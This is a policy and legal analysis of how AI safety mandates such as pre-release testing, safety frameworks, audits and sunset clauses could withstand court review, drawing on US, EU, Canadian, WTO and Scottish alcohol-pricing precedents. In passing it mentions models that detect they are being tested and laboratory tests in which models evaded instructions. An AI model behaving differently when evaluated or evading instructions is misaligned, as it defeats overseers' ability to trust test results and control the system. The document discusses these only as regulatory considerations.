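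Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Suppose one of them passes, and the new regulator orders every developer above 10²⁶ operations to hand over each model for 30 days of testing before release, with tests for help with biological weapons and for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. To survive a lawsuit, the record would need:

- **Authority.** The regulator must point to words in the statute that cover the rule. If the statute mentions only release, a rule that also covers a company's internal use of a model could fail at once.
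- **The danger.** The break-ins that companies disclosed are good evidence on cyberattacks. On biological weapons the regulator would need to combine test scores, expert opinion and the Boston trial, and say openly that they do not agree.
- **The test.** The regulator should explain what a score predicts, and how it will treat a model that suspects it is in a test. Hiding these weaknesses would be riskier than admitting them, because a challenger will find them.
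- **The alternatives.** Developers could run the tests themselves while officials repeat a random sample. The regulator would also have to choose between private and government testers. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.
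- **Capacity.** The institute adds that a testing requirement has force only if the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. A rule that leaves models in a queue would have all the costs of delay and little of the benefit.
- **Costs, and answers to comments.** The regulator should put figures on what it can, and explain why it cannot put figures on the rest.

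The delay will probably cost more than the tests. Suppose six developers each release four models a year, each test costs $2 million, and each 30-day delay costs $20 million in lost sales (all invented figures). Testing then costs $48 million a year and delay $480 million. If the disaster the rule is meant to prevent would cost $50 billion, the rule has to lower the disaster's yearly probability by about one percentage point to break even. If the testers work alongside the developer's own final checks and cause no delay, a reduction of about a tenth of a point is enough.

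A regulator could publish this calculation without claiming to know the true probability. The calculation would show how effective the tests need to be, and experts could then say whether that is plausible. The regulator would still need some reason to think the tests help at all.

### How Congress could lower the burden

The words of the statute decide much of this in advance, as older cases show:

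| Wording | Case | What the agency had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions "will endanger" public health | *Ethyl* (1976) | Show a significant risk, not actual harm |
| Standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe work | Benzene (1980) | Find a significant risk before acting |
| Air standards "requisite to protect the public health" | *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) | Set the standard without considering cost |
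| Regulation that is "appropriate and necessary" | *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) | Consider cost before deciding to regulate |

The most effective step is for Congress to impose the duty itself. The July 2026 text of the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) required frameworks and yearly compliance audits, and gave an Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks. A developer could use the APA to argue that a particular requirement was irrational, but not that frameworks are useless, because Congress had already decided to require them.

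Another part of the same text would have made the regulator's job much harder. The largest developers would have had to hire a licensed verification organization, and the Under Secretary could have licensed one only after finding that every element of its plan was "adequate to ensure" acceptable risk mitigation. The bill defined "acceptable" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would therefore have had to predict that an organization's methods would guarantee this result, though nobody can measure either the benefits or the risk. A developer that wanted to delay the system could have sued over the first license. Congress could avoid this by requiring only that the plan be reasonably designed to find serious risks, judged on the best available evidence.

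The July text also let the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If a startup built a dangerous model using less computing power than the threshold, the regulator could not have covered it, whatever the evidence.

The burden of proof matters most when officials want to stop a model and the evidence is mixed. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Secretary of Commerce needed a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk to issue a final order, and had to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A final order lasted 90 days, and renewing it required a new finding. A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would go further, requiring Commerce to persuade a federal judge of a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion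 in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under either set of rules, a model would stay on sale if its test results were inconclusive.

Licensing can reverse that. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that it is safe and effective, and if its trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. If MONITOR's approval process worked the same way, a developer with ambiguous results would have to wait. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act falls between these approaches. The National Security Agency would get 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. That limit also makes the rule easier to defend, since the regulator can state the longest delay the rule will cause.

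Deadlines also affect the quality of the record. FRONTIER's 180-day deadline would leave little time to propose a rule, read the comments and answer them, and the SEC lost the buyback case partly because it had not answered commenters. Most of SAFE's measures would not start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait given the pace of AI. The regulator could use those months to run trial evaluations and publish the results before its first rule reached a judge. Meanwhile, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model.

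## Proportionality and precaution in Europe, Canada and trade law

Courts outside the United States often judge safety laws by proportionality. A measure must suit its aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose too great a burden for what it achieves. EU judges apply these tests to laws on cattle hormones, phone charges and cigarette packs, but how closely they examine the evidence depends largely on who made the law.

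### How EU judges review EU laws

In 1988 the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, banned several hormones that farmers gave to cattle. Drug companies sued, and in the European Court of Justice's *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), usually called *Fedesa*, the judges set out the test in steps:

1. **Suitability.** Is the measure appropriate for achieving a legitimate aim?
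2. **Necessity.** If several measures would work, did lawmakers choose the least burdensome?
3. **Balance.** Are the disadvantages out of proportion to the aim?

The companies argued that the ban was unenforceable and would create a black market, that information would calm consumers just as well, and that traders would lose too much money. They also claimed that scientific evidence showed five of the hormones to be safe. The Court declined to investigate that claim, because national authorities had disagreed about the danger and lawmakers were entitled to respond with a ban. Where EU lawmakers have broad discretion, a law fails only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" for its aim. In practice, this is close to how the US Supreme Court treated Minnesota's ban on plastic milk jugs.

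The European Court of Justice upheld price caps on mobile roaming in a case brought by Vodafone and three other operators, summarized in the Court's *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010). Customers were paying an average of €1.15 a minute, more than five times what the wholesale service cost to provide. The Court noted that the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had studied the alternatives exhaustively before proposing the caps, and that the caps would expire.

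Such preparation matters because EU lawmakers, unlike American ones, may have to show a court what they considered. In 2004 the Council, in which the member states' governments vote on laws, changed the subsidies for cotton so that only 35% of the old support still depended on growing it. The Commission had compared likely profits under the new scheme but left out fixed labour costs, such as the work of farmers and their families. Nobody had examined the effect on the ginning plants that process raw cotton, although raw cotton can't travel far. The scheme therefore violated proportionality, according to the European Court of Justice's *The Court of Justice annuls the new support scheme for cotton* (2006). The judgment required the institutions to be able "at the very least" to set out the basic facts on which they relied, but did not decide whose cost figures were right.

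A 2020 EU rule on trucks failed for the same reason. It required vehicles used in international transport to return to their home base every eight weeks, and seven member states challenged it along with several related rules. The European Court of Justice's *The Court broadly confirms the validity of the Mobility Package* (2024) reports that the judges upheld the related rules but annulled this one, because the Parliament and the Council had not shown that they had enough information to assess its proportionality. Lawmakers had added the rule to the Commission's proposal without an impact assessment.

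In these two cases, EU lawmakers faced something like the review that American agencies face. NHTSA lost the seatbelt case for failing to consider an obvious option, and the Council lost the cotton case for failing to consider obvious costs.

### Acting before the science is settled

The precautionary principle allows authorities to act on a serious risk before the science is settled. The leading EU case concerned BSE, or mad cow disease. In March 1996 scientists advising the British government announced a possible link between BSE and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in people. Within days the European Commission banned the export of British cattle and beef to any country.

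In *The Queen v Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1998), the European Court of Justice upheld a ban on British beef exports and held that authorities need not wait until a risk to health is "fully apparent". The Commission's veterinary committee had concluded that the available data could not prove that people could catch BSE. One member added that the data on muscle meat came from only nine cattle, too few to be confident that the meat was safe. Farmers argued that Britain already had adequate protections. The judges noted that the ban was temporary, that the Commission had promised to review it after more research, and that inspectors had found many slaughterhouses breaking the existing rules.

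In 2002 the EU's lower court considered how much evidence of a risk the EU needed to ban a product. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers used to make animals grow faster, because bacteria might become resistant to it and spread to people. Its manufacturer, Pfizer, sued. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case, quotes the court as ruling that the EU did not need "conclusive scientific evidence" of the risk, but could not act on "a purely hypothetical approach" based on conjecture that nobody had scientifically verified. The court upheld the ban, although the EU's own scientific advisers had seen no immediate danger. It let lawmakers depart from expert advice if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

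The precautionary principle lowers the proof needed that a danger exists, but does much less to lower the proof needed that a remedy works. The remedy in both cases was simple, because beef kept in Britain cannot infect people in France. A regulator could use precaution to justify concern about an AI model, but would still have to explain why a test would help.

### Minimum alcohol prices in Scotland

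The European case closest to the dispute over AI mandates concerned cheap alcohol. Both sides accepted that heavy drinking was harmful but disagreed about whether the chosen remedy was needed.

In 2012 the Scottish Parliament passed a law to stop shops selling alcohol below a minimum price, which the government planned to set at 50 pence per unit (10 millilitres of pure alcohol). *Case Note C-333/14 Scotch Whisky Association and Others v Lord Advocate* (Greaves, 2020) reports that legislators relied on evidence that people drink less as prices rise. Much of the support for this particular policy came from a computer model built at the University of Sheffield.

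The Scotch Whisky Association and other trade groups sued. A minimum price restricts trade within the EU because a foreign producer with lower costs can't pass the saving on to shoppers. Scotland therefore had to justify the law on health grounds. The trade groups argued that a higher tax would protect health equally well and restrict trade less.

Suppose, for illustration, that a large bottle of strong cider contains 22 units and costs £4, and a bottle of whisky contains 28 units and costs £25. The minimum price would raise the cider to £11 and would not change the price of the whisky. A tax that raised the cider to £11 would add about 32 pence per unit, so the whisky would cost about £9 more. The tax lets the cheaper producer keep its price advantage, but it also raises prices for people who drink moderately.

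In December 2015, the EU Court readily accepted that a minimum price was suitable, because Scotland had adopted it as part of a wider alcohol strategy. Necessity was harder, because Scotland had described a "twofold" aim of reducing drinking by heavy drinkers and, secondarily, by everyone. The judges reasoned that a tax would also help with the general aim, which counted in favor of a tax. As summarised in TaxLive's *Scotch Whisky Association*, EU law ruled out the minimum price if a less restrictive measure such as higher duties would be enough, and the national court had to decide whether it would.

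The EU Court also said that Scotland had to produce evidence from which national judges could reasonably conclude that the measure was suitable and necessary. Scotland did not have to prove that no other conceivable measure would work as well. The judges had to use the evidence available when they ruled, which might be much newer than the law. This helps a government whose evidence improves while it waits for a judgment, but not EU lawmakers, whom the Court judges on the information they had when they adopted a law.

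Bartlett and MacCulloch (2019), in *Evidence and Proportionality in Free Movement Cases*, criticise the ruling for borrowing its reasoning from cases on tobacco prices. They argue that raising all tobacco prices makes sense because all smoking is harmful, whereas drinking ranges from low-risk to deadly. They also say Scotland encouraged the court's mistake by describing its aim so broadly.

Scotland then narrowed its case to stress the aim of helping the people most harmed by cheap alcohol. New Sheffield research, published in April 2016, supported a policy with that aim. In November 2017 seven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. Lord Mance accepted that a government may refine its aims as evidence improves, as long as the narrower aim falls within the original one. A tax was clearly worse for the narrower aim, since it would burden people whose drinking does little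 harm.

Lord Mance doubted that judges should attempt the third step, balance. Health and trade were "two essentially incomparable values", and he thought legislators should decide how much weight to give health. But he agreed with an adviser to the EU Court that minimum pricing was "somewhat experimental", because nobody could predict how shops and drinkers would react. MacCulloch (2017), in *Minimum Alcohol Pricing is Appropriate & Necessary*, thinks Lord Mance was reassured by the law's sunset clause, which would end the policy after six years unless the Scottish Parliament reviewed its effects and renewed it.

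*Minimum Alcohol Pricing* (2018), an article in the Modern Law Review, argues that the Supreme Court "sidestepped" the EU Court's concerns about necessity, but also criticises those concerns as poorly thought out.

Researchers could measure the effects of Scotland's minimum price once it took effect on 1 May 2018. Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing (MUP) on alcohol-attributable deaths*, compared Scotland with England, which had no minimum price, and estimated that over two and a half years the policy reduced deaths caused wholly by alcohol by 13.4% and hospital admissions by 4.1%. The final official evaluation, Public Health Scotland's *Minimum unit pricing reduces alcohol-related harm to health* (2023), also reported that alcohol sales fell by 3%, and that men and people in the poorest 40% of areas benefited most.

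The result depends on the comparison with England. Alcohol deaths in Scotland rose from 1,136 in 2018 to 1,276 in 2022, so a simple before-and-after count would have made the policy look like a failure. The study period also included the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have changed drinking differently in the two countries. Public Health Scotland called the evidence on deaths strong and the fall in admissions less certain.

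Critics had other reasonable complaints. The Herald reported that the evaluation found only "limited evidence" that the heaviest drinkers drank less, and that some poorer people with alcohol dependency cut back on food as prices rose. After a Scottish legislator complained about how the results were presented, the UK Statistics Authority found the final report clear and impartial. Public Health Scotland's *Update to Minimum Unit Pricing (MUP) for alcohol* explains that the agency reworded a short summary in response to the authority's feedback, to make clear that the figures were estimates.

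The sunset clause led the Scottish Parliament to reconsider the policy, as intended. In April 2024 Parliament voted to keep it and raised the minimum price to 65 pence from that September, because inflation had reduced the real value of the original price.

The lawsuit delayed the policy by about five years. More than 1,000 people a year were dying from alcohol in Scotland, so if the 13.4% estimate is right and would have applied earlier, the delay led to more than 600 additional deaths. The effects of a mandate on frontier AI models are unlikely to be measured as clearly, because there would be no comparison population like England's.

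### Canada's "reasoned apprehension of harm"

Canadian judges use a similar test for laws that limit constitutional rights, including free speech. The government must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that its aim is pressing, that the law is rationally connected to the aim, that it impairs the right as little as reasonably possible, and that its benefits outweigh its harms.

*RJR-MacDonald v. Canada* (1995) concerned a law that banned nearly all tobacco advertising and required health warnings on packs without attributing them to the government. No study conclusively showed that advertising increased smoking. Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that scientific proof was unnecessary and that common sense could establish the link. The government still lost, five to four. It had not shown that a partial ban, such as one on advertising aimed at young people, would be less effective, and it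 had refused to disclose its own study of the alternatives. It also had not explained why the warnings had to be unattributed. Parliament passed a narrower law with attributed warnings, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it in 2007.

The government's evidence was also thin in *Harper v. Canada* (2004), which concerned limits on how much outside groups could spend on election advertising. The majority held that when social science is inconclusive, judges may rely on a "reasoned apprehension" of harm. They upheld the limits even though nobody had measured how much such spending distorted Canadian elections. The dissenters thought that the limits prevented citizens from communicating effectively and that the government had shown no real problem.

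The American government lost on similarly inconclusive evidence in the *Playboy* case. The Canadian government could probably justify a law requiring AI safety frameworks on the basis of a reasoned apprehension of catastrophe. But after *RJR-MacDonald*, it would be unwise to hide any study it had made of milder options.

### Plain cigarette packs at the World Trade Organization

In December 2012 Australia made tobacco companies sell cigarettes in drab packs without logos. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules bar product standards that restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate aim.

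Both sides hired economists to analyse the same smoking figures. On average, 19.4% of Australians smoked in the 34 months before the change and 17.2% in the 34 months after. An analysis commissioned by the Australian government attributed about a quarter of that fall, 0.55 percentage points, to the new packs. Experts for the complaining countries found no effect. Australia also enlarged its graphic health warnings on the same day and raised tobacco taxes repeatedly, so neither side could cleanly isolate the effect of removing the logos.

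In 2018 a WTO panel found that the packs and the larger warnings together contributed to reducing smoking. The complaining countries had to show that a milder measure would contribute as much. They proposed higher taxes, a minimum purchasing age of 21, better advertising campaigns and official approval of each pack design. The panel rejected all four, and the Appellate Body upheld the overall result in 2020.

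Australia therefore won without proving exactly how much plain packaging achieved. Like Scotland, it could describe its measure as one part of a strategy, to be used alongside taxes. A state defending an AI audit could likewise say that the audit supplements incident reports and government testing, so they are not alternatives to it.

The WTO rule on product standards covers goods, but countries mostly trade AI models as services, which fall under different rules. The WTO's appeals system has also stopped working for lack of judges. A trade case against an AI mandate would therefore be hard to bring and even harder to finish, but the panel's treatment of the data is still a useful example.

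### The EU's duties for the largest models

The evidence behind the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" is thinner than the evidence behind the rest of the Act.

The Commission published an impact assessment with its original proposal in April 2021, after an internal review board had rejected an early draft and approved a revised one. The assessment covered AI for particular high-risk uses, such as hiring. It estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and described the benefits mostly in words. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's figures replied that the think tank had assumed companies did none of the required work already.

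Neither estimate covered the duties for the largest models, because the 2021 proposal did not contain them. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations and settled the computing threshold in December 2023. A few weeks earlier, France, Germany and Italy had objected to imposing untested rules on such models and proposed codes of conduct instead.

A company could compare this to the truck rule, which lawmakers also added without an impact assessment. The EU's best reply is that lawmakers may rely on other information. By 2023 they had heard from many researchers and companies, and OpenAI had published its tests of GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. The duties are also milder than an order to drive a truck home every eight weeks, and a developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold. The record is probably good enough, but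 the Court has annulled laws for gaps like this one.

The closest precedent favors the EU. In the European Court of Justice's *Pillbox v Secretary of State for Health* (2016), a seller of electronic cigarettes challenged rules that made manufacturers submit information about a product's ingredients and emissions six months before selling it, report sales every year, and collect reports of ill effects. Scientists disagreed about how harmful e-cigarettes were. The Court upheld the rules, holding that the identified and potential risks required lawmakers to act consistently with the precautionary principle. The AI Act's evaluation and incident duties are much like those for e-cigarettes.

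The precautionary principle would help the EU more with some AI risks than with others. The EU treaty mentions the principle only for the environment, but judges have extended it to health. That extension covers biological attacks, and the Boston laboratory trial leaves real uncertainty about that risk. The EU hardly needs the principle for cyberattacks, because developers have disclosed actual break-ins. Loss of control is the risk a developer would most likely call "purely hypothetical". The EU could cite laboratory tests in which models evaded instructions, though scientists disagree about what those tests predict.

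The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of it. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. This choice makes the burden easier to defend as necessary, because a developer with a better method may use it.

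No member state asked the Court to annul the Act within the two months that the treaty allows. A developer can still argue that the Act's duties are invalid when the Commission uses its powers against it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may also require safeguards when an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk.

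The EU judges could change the size of a fine, and they would probably review an order to withdraw a model more closely than the Act itself. As in the BSE case, the Commission would have a stronger case if the order were temporary and it kept collecting evidence. The standard falls between two American approaches, the finding of imminent catastrophe in FRONTIER's July text and the proof of safety required of a drug company before it can sell a drug.

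### One adjustable test instead of fixed levels

| Where | Who has to show what | Which evidence counts | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU court reviewing an EU law | Challenger: the law is manifestly inappropriate. Lawmakers: they considered the relevant facts | What lawmakers had when they acted | The law usually stands |
| National court reviewing a national law that restricts EU trade | The state: its measure is suitable and necessary | Everything available at judgment | The law stands if the state's conclusion is reasonable |
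| Canadian court reviewing a limit on a right | The government, on the balance of probabilities | Studies, logic and common sense | A reasoned fear of harm may be enough, unless milder options go unanswered |
| WTO panel reviewing a product standard | Complaining country: a milder measure would achieve as much | Data from both sides | The measure usually stands |

An American judge first decides whether a safety framework is commercial or non-commercial speech, and that decision determines the test. A European judge would ask the same three questions either way. Because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression and the freedom to run a business, a duty to speak would lead the judge to examine the law somewhat more closely, but under the same test.

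Proportionality therefore avoids the sudden jump between lenient and strict review. A state can lose for ignoring a good alternative, but it does not have to disprove every conceivable one. The outcome is hard to predict, however. On similar evidence about alcohol taxes, the EU Court leaned one way and the UK Supreme Court decided the other way, mainly because they described Scotland's aim differently. An American state can often predict the outcome once it knows the level of scrutiny, although the level itself is hard to predict.

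## Sunsets, pilots and reviews that produce the missing evidence

Scotland put an expiry date on its minimum alcohol price, and by the time its Parliament voted on renewal, researchers had estimated how many deaths the policy had prevented. A legislature that passes an AI mandate on thin evidence could also set an expiry date and collect evidence before the renewal vote. It would have to choose what to measure before the law takes effect, because counting incidents, the obvious choice, will rarely show in time whether the mandate works.

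### Why incident counts cannot settle it

Suppose a mandate covers 15 developers that would otherwise average 0.2 serious incidents each a year. Over three years, officials would expect 15 × 0.2 × 3 = 9 incidents without the mandate. If it halved the rate, which would be a remarkable success, they would expect 4.5.

The count will vary by luck. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare and independent events, a mandate with no effect would be followed by four or fewer incidents 5.5% of the time, and by three or fewer 2.1% of the time. An evaluator who applies the usual 5% threshold therefore needs a count of three or fewer to find a significant effect. If the mandate halves incidents, the count will be that low only 34% of the time, so the evaluator will report no significant effect 66% of the time even though the law works well.

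On these figures, it would take seven years for the chance of detecting the effect to pass 80%. The example also assumes, generously, that officials know the old rate exactly. If they have to estimate it from the three years before the law, the chance of detection falls to about 25%. The catastrophes that SB 53 defines are much rarer than one incident per developer every five years.

A reporting duty also distorts the count of incidents. Suppose there used to be 9 incidents and officials heard of 3. If the mandate halves the real number to 4.5 and officials now hear of 90%, they will hear of about 4. The known total rises by a third even though the real total falls by half. When legislators pass the law, they should state in the legislative record that they expect this rise, or opponents will cite it as proof that the law failed.

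### What to measure instead

The earlier steps, such as honest testing and prompt reporting, happen often enough to measure.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reported test results that a second team can reproduce | Choose tests at random and rerun them without showing the team the developer's score | A reproducible test may still not predict danger |
| Agreement between auditors | Give two auditors the same files separately | Both may approve almost everything |
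| Time to report | Count the days from the incident, not from its discovery | Incidents that nobody notices never enter the figures |
| Changes after a finding | Check 90 days later what the developer did | A developer can make a trivial change |

Suppose a state reruns 100 tests in the first year and 100 in the third, and the share it cannot reproduce falls from 30% to 15%. A standard comparison of the two years would have about an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, and could do so four years sooner than incident counts could. The real chance would be somewhat lower, because tests from the same developer tend to succeed or fail together.

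Agreement between auditors needs a correction for chance. If two auditors each mark 90% of items as satisfactory at random, they will agree on about 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), so an agreement rate of 85% would be poor.

None of these measures shows that harm has fallen. In Gujarat, more honest audits led to less pollution, but the regulator there could shut down plants. Where officials have no such power, as in California, the record of what developers changed is the most informative of the four measures.

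Lawmakers have written parts of this into bills. Bennett records that the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have made developers describe how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. The final law does not include that duty. The Illinois General Assembly requires developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their assessments so that others can verify claims about a model, but it did not assign any official to rerun the tests.

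### Expiry dates

A sunset clause puts a law's supporters at a disadvantage when the evidence is inconclusive, because the law ends unless they persuade legislators again. Under an ordinary review clause, the law continues unless its critics persuade legislators to act.

Sunset clauses usually fail because legislators renew laws out of habit. A California law requires the state's Department of Technology to send legislators a yearly report on the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use, and the duty ends on 1 January 2029. In January 2026 the state Senate voted to extend it to 2032, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 719* (2025). The extension may well be justified, but senators voted almost three years before the deadline, so they could not consider the reports due before then.

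A useful law can also lapse because legislators are busy or a few opponents block the vote. A poorly chosen renewal test would make this more likely. If a statute allowed renewal only after a statistically significant fall in incidents, the mandate in the example above would expire two times out of three, even though it had halved incidents.

### Scheduled reviews

The EU's AI Act has no general expiry date, but Article 112 schedules reviews. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the European Commission must report by 2 August 2028 on the list of high-risk uses, the transparency rules and the supervision system. A report on the Act as a whole is due a year later, and both reports recur every four years.

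The Commission will have little to evaluate on high-risk systems when its first report is due in 2028, because the EU postponed the duties for those systems in July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law-firm briefing, calls the changes the first formal amendments to the Act. The duties for uses such as hiring will start on 2 December 2027, eight months before the report is due, and those for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys will start on the day it is due. The Commission will, however, have three years of experience with general-purpose models.

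The first report must also pay special attention to the resources of national authorities, the fines they impose, technical standards, and how many companies enter the market. This information can show whether governments are enforcing the Act and whether it is deterring start-ups, but not whether a required risk assessment finds real risks. Article 112 requires the Commission to consider effects on health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes amendments, but it does not specify how to measure them.

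California's review of SB 53 is more frequent and narrower. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence every year and recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The department could therefore tell legislators that the computing threshold is outdated, but the statute does not require it to assess whether the safety frameworks are useful. An earlier draft let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that power among the concessions to the bill's opponents.

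Illinois requires a broader review. From January 2029, its emergency management agency must report annually on incidents and on developments relevant to the law's purposes, and may recommend changes to any part of the law. Because frameworks and audits do not become compulsory until January 2028, the first report may draw on only one round of audits.

### Pilots and sandboxes

In a pilot, a government applies a rule to some people or companies for a limited time and compares them with the rest. For example, in 2005 the SEC suspended certain limits on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) for about a third of the 3,000 largest American stocks. The results suggested that the limits did little, and the SEC repealed them for all stocks in 2007. After the 2008 financial crisis, it brought back a narrower limit. A pilot shows how a rule works only under the conditions at the time,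 and this one ran in a calm market.

The SEC's next attempt at a large experiment was better designed than any review of an AI law, but it failed in court. Stock exchanges charge fees to some traders and pay rebates to others, and experts disagreed about whether this harmed investors. In 2018 the SEC planned to choose 1,460 stocks at random, cap the fees for half of them and ban the rebates for the other half. It would collect data for six months before and after the trial, which would end after one year unless the SEC extended it to two.

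The exchanges sued, and the D.C. Circuit threw out the plan in *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020). The SEC had not identified a problem or proposed a solution, and wanted only to "shock the market" and study the result. Congress had given the SEC a general power to make rules to carry out the securities laws, but the court held that such a power does not cover costly requirements imposed just to gather data.

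One judge disagreed on that point, according to Sherry (2020) in *Court vacates SEC's NMS transaction fee pilot*. She thought agencies may run experiments without specific permission from Congress, but that the SEC should have explained more clearly what problem it suspected. In a later case, the D.C. Circuit (2025) noted that the SEC then proposed concrete rule changes instead of another pilot.

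A federal AI regulator would face the same objection if it required audits from a random half of developers only to study the effects. It could reduce the risk by treating the audit as a trial version of a rule it expects to adopt. Congress could remove most of the risk by adding one sentence to the statute authorizing such trials.

In a regulatory sandbox, companies volunteer to develop or test a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relief from certain rules. The EU's July amendments introduced new sandboxes, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). A sandbox can teach officials how a technology works and which rules are hard to follow, but it is a poor test of whether a mandate reduces harm, because the companies that volunteer are probably more careful than those that don't.

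Relying on volunteers creates another problem, which Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011), in *Randomizing Law*, call a one-way ratchet. People will volunteer for a chance of lighter treatment but not for a chance of stricter treatment, so a voluntary trial can only test relaxing a rule. Once its audits are compulsory, Illinois could still run such a trial by inviting developers to enter a lottery for a year's exemption and then rerunning the same number of tests at the winners and the losers.

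### Start dates by lottery

A government that plans to apply a rule to everyone eventually can choose by lottery who must comply first. The second group serves as the comparison until it joins. New York City could have done this with its hiring law by requiring a randomly chosen half of employers to get audits in 2023 and the rest in 2024. Both groups would have had to file their selection rates confidentially from the start so the city could compare them.

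Abramowicz and colleagues recommend randomizing the smallest unit that keeps the two groups from affecting each other. In their example, giving each driver a different speed limit would endanger everyone on the road, so a trial should assign limits to whole counties or states. Employers often buy the same hiring software, so if a vendor fixes its tool after the first group's audits, the second group gets the fix too, and the audits will appear to have achieved nothing. The city should therefore assign start dates by tool rather than by employer.

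Fifteen frontier developers are too few to divide into groups for comparison, but a lottery could divide their model releases instead. If each developer releases four models a year, the lottery could send 30 of the 60 to an outside auditor before launch and the other 30 afterwards. Officials could then compare how often developers in each group added a safeguard before launch. Developers would not know in advance which models would be audited before launch, so they might take more care with all of them. That would improve safety but make the audits look less effective than they are.

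A company that has to comply earlier than its rival will complain of unequal treatment. American courts have been fairly tolerant of policy experiments that treat people differently. In *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), a case about work requirements for welfare recipients, Judge Henry Friendly wrote that equal protection does not force a state to choose between doing nothing and acting statewide. *Randomization in Adjudication* (Samaha, 2009) also finds that judges tend to accept deliberate randomness outside the courtroom. These precedents concern rational basis review, so they would help defend a lottery for audits or inspections. If the lottery decided who must publish a statement, a judge might apply a stricter test and ask why the state could not learn the same thing from volunteers.

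### Duties that grow with the evidence

Some laws start with light duties and add heavier ones. Illinois requires large developers to file basic information about themselves a year before the duties on frameworks and audits begin. The dates are fixed, so the audits will begin whatever the first filings contain. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the audit duty begins. Sharing the results with the state would give it a baseline.

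A legislature could instead make later requirements depend on earlier results. For example, a statute might begin by requiring disclosure and having the state re-test 100 randomly chosen results a year, then require audits from the following January if more than 20 of those results cannot be reproduced. Abramowicz and colleagues call such a design self-executing, and recommend it because legislatures may ignore even solid evidence. It can also help a bill pass, since legislators who expect honest reports and legislators who expect false ones can both vote for it, each expecting the results to prove them right.

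The trigger will sometimes be wrong. If the true failure rate is 15%, it will still set off audits by chance about 7% of the time. If the true rate is 25%, it will fail to set them off about 15% of the time. The state would also rerun only six or seven tests per developer, too few to judge each company separately, so a careful developer might have to pay for audits because of a careless one. An automatic trigger therefore suits a moderate step such as an audit better than a ban on releasing models.

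### What to write down at the start

A legislature that wants to learn from its law should record four things: whether the law aims to inform people, reduce harm or both; the evidence from similar laws, including studies that found no effect; the alternatives legislators considered; and the smallest improvement that would justify keeping the law. If legislators set that last figure before they see any results, they cannot adjust it later to suit their side.

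The statute itself could then do the following:

- start collecting figures a year before the main duties begin, so that there is a "before" to compare with
- authorize the agency to choose start dates, audits and re-tests by lottery, and name learning as a purpose
- require developers to keep each tested model available for re-testing
- give an independent evaluator the unredacted reports, and require publication of the findings
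- set the expiry date at least a year after the evaluator's report

If the duties began in January 2028, the evaluator could report in mid-2031 on three full years, and the law could expire at the end of 2032 unless legislators renewed it. A state sued in the meantime would also have figures to show a judge.

Companies will object that they cannot plan around a law that may expire. This is a small problem for reporting duties, because a company can stop writing reports at little cost, but a larger one for audits. A firm that spends $3 million building an audit team has to recover $1 million a year if the duty lasts three years, but $500,000 a year if it lasts six. Short expiry dates could therefore deter the auditors the law needs. A legislature could give audits a longer term than disclosures, or replace automatic expiry with a vote triggered by the evaluator's report.

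A second objection is that companies will tailor their testing to the measures. A developer that knows the state reruns tests may choose tests that are easy to reproduce and reveal little. Rerunning a random selection prevents a developer from preparing only the tests that the state will check, but not from choosing easy tests. The evaluator should be free to add its own tests, and legislators should expect to replace the measures every few years.

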